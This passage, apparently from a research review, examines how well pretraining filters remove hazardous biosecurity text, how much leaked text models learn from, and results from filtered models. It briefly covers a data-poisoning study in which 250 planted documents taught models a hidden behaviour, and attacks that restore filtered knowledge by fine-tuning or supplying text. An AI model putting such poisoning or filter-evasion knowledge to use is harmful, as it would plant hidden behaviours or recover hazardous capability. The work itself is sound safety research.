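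In the published version of *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open over time. Recent reports tend to describe filters for harmful content in very general terms, and most developers don't release the code or the results. For ten models or model families, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of such filters.

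Developers have some reason to be careful about publishing a detailed list of the layouts a filter misses, because it could help someone get hazardous text into a future corpus. Publishing recall by document length on a harmless proxy would reveal much less, but would still let outsiders judge whether the filter handles long documents properly.

Open research projects publish more, but they also leave gaps. Mendu and colleagues, for example, don't report results by page length. The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that the classifier had overrated the severity of most documents it placed in its middle classes. On a second reading, 85% of the documents it had scored 3 out of 5 got a lower score, as did 98% of those it had scored 4.

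O'Brien and colleagues report blocklist recall only for all document lengths combined. They did not measure recall on the real corpus because they considered it too difficult to label enough documents. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since filtering brought their models close to chance on the benchmark. The evidence for this is mixed. When the strong-filter model had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, it scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing. On multiple-choice questions selected to be hard to guess, it scored 35.4%, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model. Neither score shows which documents the filter missed, but O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code and training data, so other researchers could audit the kept text.

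## How much missed text a model learns from

A hazardous passage that gets past a filter does harm only if the language model learns from it. Some researchers think a few missed passages could do harm, because models can learn from short stretches of text. But in studies of factual recall, models are poor at remembering facts that appear only a few times in training, so scattered misses should do little harm.

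### Evidence that small leaks matter

GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some basic French although its developers trained it on English documents. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, some of those documents contained a French phrase or sentence, which was apparently enough for the model to learn from.

Rathi and Radford also measured what happens when a filter makes more mistakes. Their best token classifier agreed with the autoencoder labels on 89% of tokens. They flipped each of its verdicts with probability r, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones were lost. The error rate then becomes:

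error = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

Flipping 5% of the filter's verdicts raises its error rate from 11% to 14.9%. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million parameters for each share of flipped verdicts. They found that a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but made little difference when it was already high.

Those flips scattered the misses evenly, so the models saw a few medical words from almost every medical passage. A blind spot leaves some passages whole while the filter removes others completely, and the experiment doesn't show how much that difference would matter. The remedy may differ too. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can filter well if the developer sets a very low threshold and trains a large enough model to make up for the lost harmless text, but a low threshold can't catch a page that the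 classifier never reads.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish. They tried to stop it learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish text, but deliberately left a random share of that text in the corpus. The filter's effect dropped quickly when even a small share remained. However, the full Spanish set had about 720 million tokens, so missing 1% would leave 7.2 million, as much text as 12,000 passages the length of the one in the sample report.

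Their second experiment is closer to a real blind spot. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One filter dropped only articles labeled as biology, while a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model trained with the stricter filter was worse at predicting biology text, probably in part because articles on neighbouring subjects contain some biology. Those articles also contain background knowledge that helps with biology, so the leaked passages may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on biology, the model trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the other needed slightly more, 92 million.

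Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates missed text better. It reserves a small set of parameters for the unwanted subject, confines what the model learns from labeled examples to those parameters, and erases them after training. What the model learns from unlabeled examples mostly ends up there too. With 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method slowed general learning by about 6%. But the unlabeled Spanish stories resembled the labeled ones, and a hazardous table may not resemble labeled prose closely enough for the method to work.

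*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to teach a hidden behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. If models learn hazardous knowledge the same way, the number of missed documents matters rather than their share of the corpus, and a filter with fixed recall offers less protection as corpora grow. Shilov and colleagues conclude from this result that larger models need more accurate classifiers. But the planted documents all taught the same behaviour, whereas 250 documents that a hazard filter missed would probably cover many subjects.

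### How often a fact has to appear

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

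This supports the view that scattered misses have little effect, but 25% is not negligible for a hazard. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents may therefore state a fact three or four times, although the model may have guessed some of its correct answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured in bits how much they learned. For example, a birth date with 67,200 possible values counts as about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw each fact 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, storage fell by a factor of 20 for useful facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for those seen 1,000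 times.

Those figures describe how much a model can store in total, so they don't mean that any single fact needs 100 exposures. The loss from junk text at 100 exposures also shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when every useful text began with a special marker. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a website's name at the start of a page. A journal's header might have a similar effect, but if a long report is split into training sequences, only the first sequence would include it.

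Learning may also begin abruptly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes thresholds in model size and in the share of knowledge-rich text in the training mixture. If hazardous knowledge has such thresholds, halving the text a filter misses could greatly reduce what the model learns or have no effect, depending on how close the corpus is to the threshold.

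The two groups of experiments mostly measured different things. Rathi and Radford's noise experiment and both of Shilov and colleagues' experiments tested how well a model predicts text on a whole subject, which almost any passage on the subject helps it do. The recall studies tested single facts, which a model can learn only from passages that state or imply them. A model could learn to write fluently about houseplants from a thousand missed pages and still not remember how much water a particular fern needs. The first kind of learning matters most for broad expertise in a hazardous field, and the second for exact details.

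### The *Deep Ignorance* models

O'Brien and colleagues compared a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data with four models of the same size, trained on data filtered with different combinations of the blocklist and the two-stage filter. The proxy knowledge scores come from two versions of a biosecurity benchmark, and guessing gives 25% on both.

| Main corpus | Annealing set | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | Average proxy knowledge | General knowledge |
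|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist only | Two stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% |

Filtering lowered average proxy knowledge from 39.66% to about 30%, which removed roughly 60–67% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Nearly all of the remaining margin comes from the multiple-choice test. The filtered models may have learned enough from missed text to recognize some right answers, or they may have used clues in the options.

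Proxy knowledge was 0.6 points lower on average with the blocklist alone throughout than with two stages throughout, and general knowledge was also slightly lower. With one model per combination, differences this small could be chance, and the ranking changes between the two tests.

The two-stage models did not know noticeably more than the blocklist-only models, which is some evidence that the second-stage classifier did not wrongly clear many important documents that the blocklist alone would have dropped. The comparison doesn't measure what the blocklist itself misses, because all four filters start with it. A hazardous table without listed terms would have reached every model.

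No published model variant isolates the effect of document length or format. O'Brien and colleagues varied the number of filtering stages, the threshold and the phase of training, but not how the filter handled long documents or tables. They also released a model filtered in two stages with a threshold of 0.5, but their table of filter results omits it. That filter dropped only 0.94% of documents in the main corpus, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. Testing this model in the same way as the others would help show how much more hazardous knowledge a model learns when its filter misses more text.

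The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, as much text as 500,000 passages like the one in the sample report. This seems to suggest that a few missed passages would teach a model very little, but the result may not carry over to pretraining. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, was 15 times lower in fine-tuning than at its peak in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that models may learn less from text in fine-tuning than from the same text in pretraining.

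The amount of text needed to restore knowledge depends heavily on how researchers measure that knowledge. In *DETER*, the largest document-filtered model caught up at predicting medical papers after 100,000 tokens, about 1/3,000 of the text O'Brien and colleagues used. A model can predict papers better by learning their style and vocabulary, while the biosecurity questions require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that restored performance fastest.

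### Clustered and scattered misses

A model might learn more from misses caused by blind spots than from the same number of random misses, because blind-spot misses cluster in long technical documents, which tend to contain detailed procedures. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of miss.

Suppose a corpus covers 100 procedures for looking after houseplants, with ten passages on each, and a filter misses 10% of the 1,000 passages. If the misses are random, about one passage per procedure stays in the corpus. If the misses are concentrated in long manuals, the filter might miss all ten passages on each of ten procedures that appear only in those manuals. The table shows how many procedures a model would learn, depending on how many passages it needs to learn one.

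| Passages needed to learn a procedure | Procedures learned from random misses | Procedures learned from clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 10 |
| 2 | 26 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10 |

Clustered misses are worse than random ones only if the model needs at least three passages to learn a procedure. If one or two are enough, the model learns more procedures from random misses. The worry about clusters therefore fits better with the view that models need repetition to learn facts than with the view that a few passages are enough.

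The table weights all passages equally, which probably understates the danger of long documents. A manual may give every step and quantity in order, while a passage from a short web page may only mention that the procedure exists. But a detail that appears in only one supplement may occur too rarely in training for the model to retain it, even when the filter misses the entire file.

A developer could test the argument in a proxy domain by training four models of the same size:

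- one with all the target text removed
- one with a fixed number of target tokens put back, chosen at random
- one with the same number put back, all from deep inside long documents
- one with those same long-document passages put back as separate short documents

The questions would need to cover the subject in general and details found only in the restored passages. If the third and fourth models both answered more questions correctly than the second, the content of the passages would probably be the reason. A difference between the third and fourth models' scores would suggest that the surrounding text had an effect.

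Small models may learn too few facts for this test. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for benchmark questions to show whether filtering had worked. Training four models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch would take more than 15,000 GPU-hours per model. It would take less compute to start from the filtered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues released after 500 billion tokens and vary only the last 50 billion.

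### Larger models

A larger model can remember rarer facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The fitted constants α and β set the weight of each factor, and γ sets the starting level. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

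Because the two terms add, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. In simpler straight-line fits, ten times as many parameters raised quality by 0.22 among Llama models, while ten times as many works on a topic raised it by 0.08 across all the model families. At those rates, a Llama model ten times larger would do equally well on a topic with about 1/600 as many works. This estimate is rough because the two slopes come from separate fits. Also, S is the number of works on a topic, not the number of times a particular reference appeared in a model's training data.

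*Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to recall which web address answers a search query, and every model saw each pair only twice. Larger models learned more from each exposure, regardless of the number of addresses. Recalling an address is much simpler than learning a procedure, but the result suggests that a large model could still learn something from a passage too rare to affect a small one.

This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale, because they compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. Both kinds predicted medical text better as they grew, but the filtered models improved more slowly, so the gap widened. They also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

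*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists scaling data curation to larger models and datasets as an open question. The largest model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so a miss rate that looks harmless at that size may be harmful in a much larger model.

### Text supplied at the time of use

Filtering can't remove text that someone puts in a prompt or that a model finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the abstract with the question, both filtered and unfiltered models did well.

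Circuit breaking, a safeguard that retrains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of hazardous text, made models much worse at using the abstracts. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can find an answer in a short text. It doesn't show that they could follow a long technical procedure or correct mistakes in one, which might require knowledge that the filter had removed.

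If a missed document is easy to find online, fixing the filter to catch it gives less protection against a model with a search tool, because the model can retrieve the document anyway. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a model may add little danger, since its user could run the same search. Fixing the filter matters more when the document is hard to find or the model has no web access.
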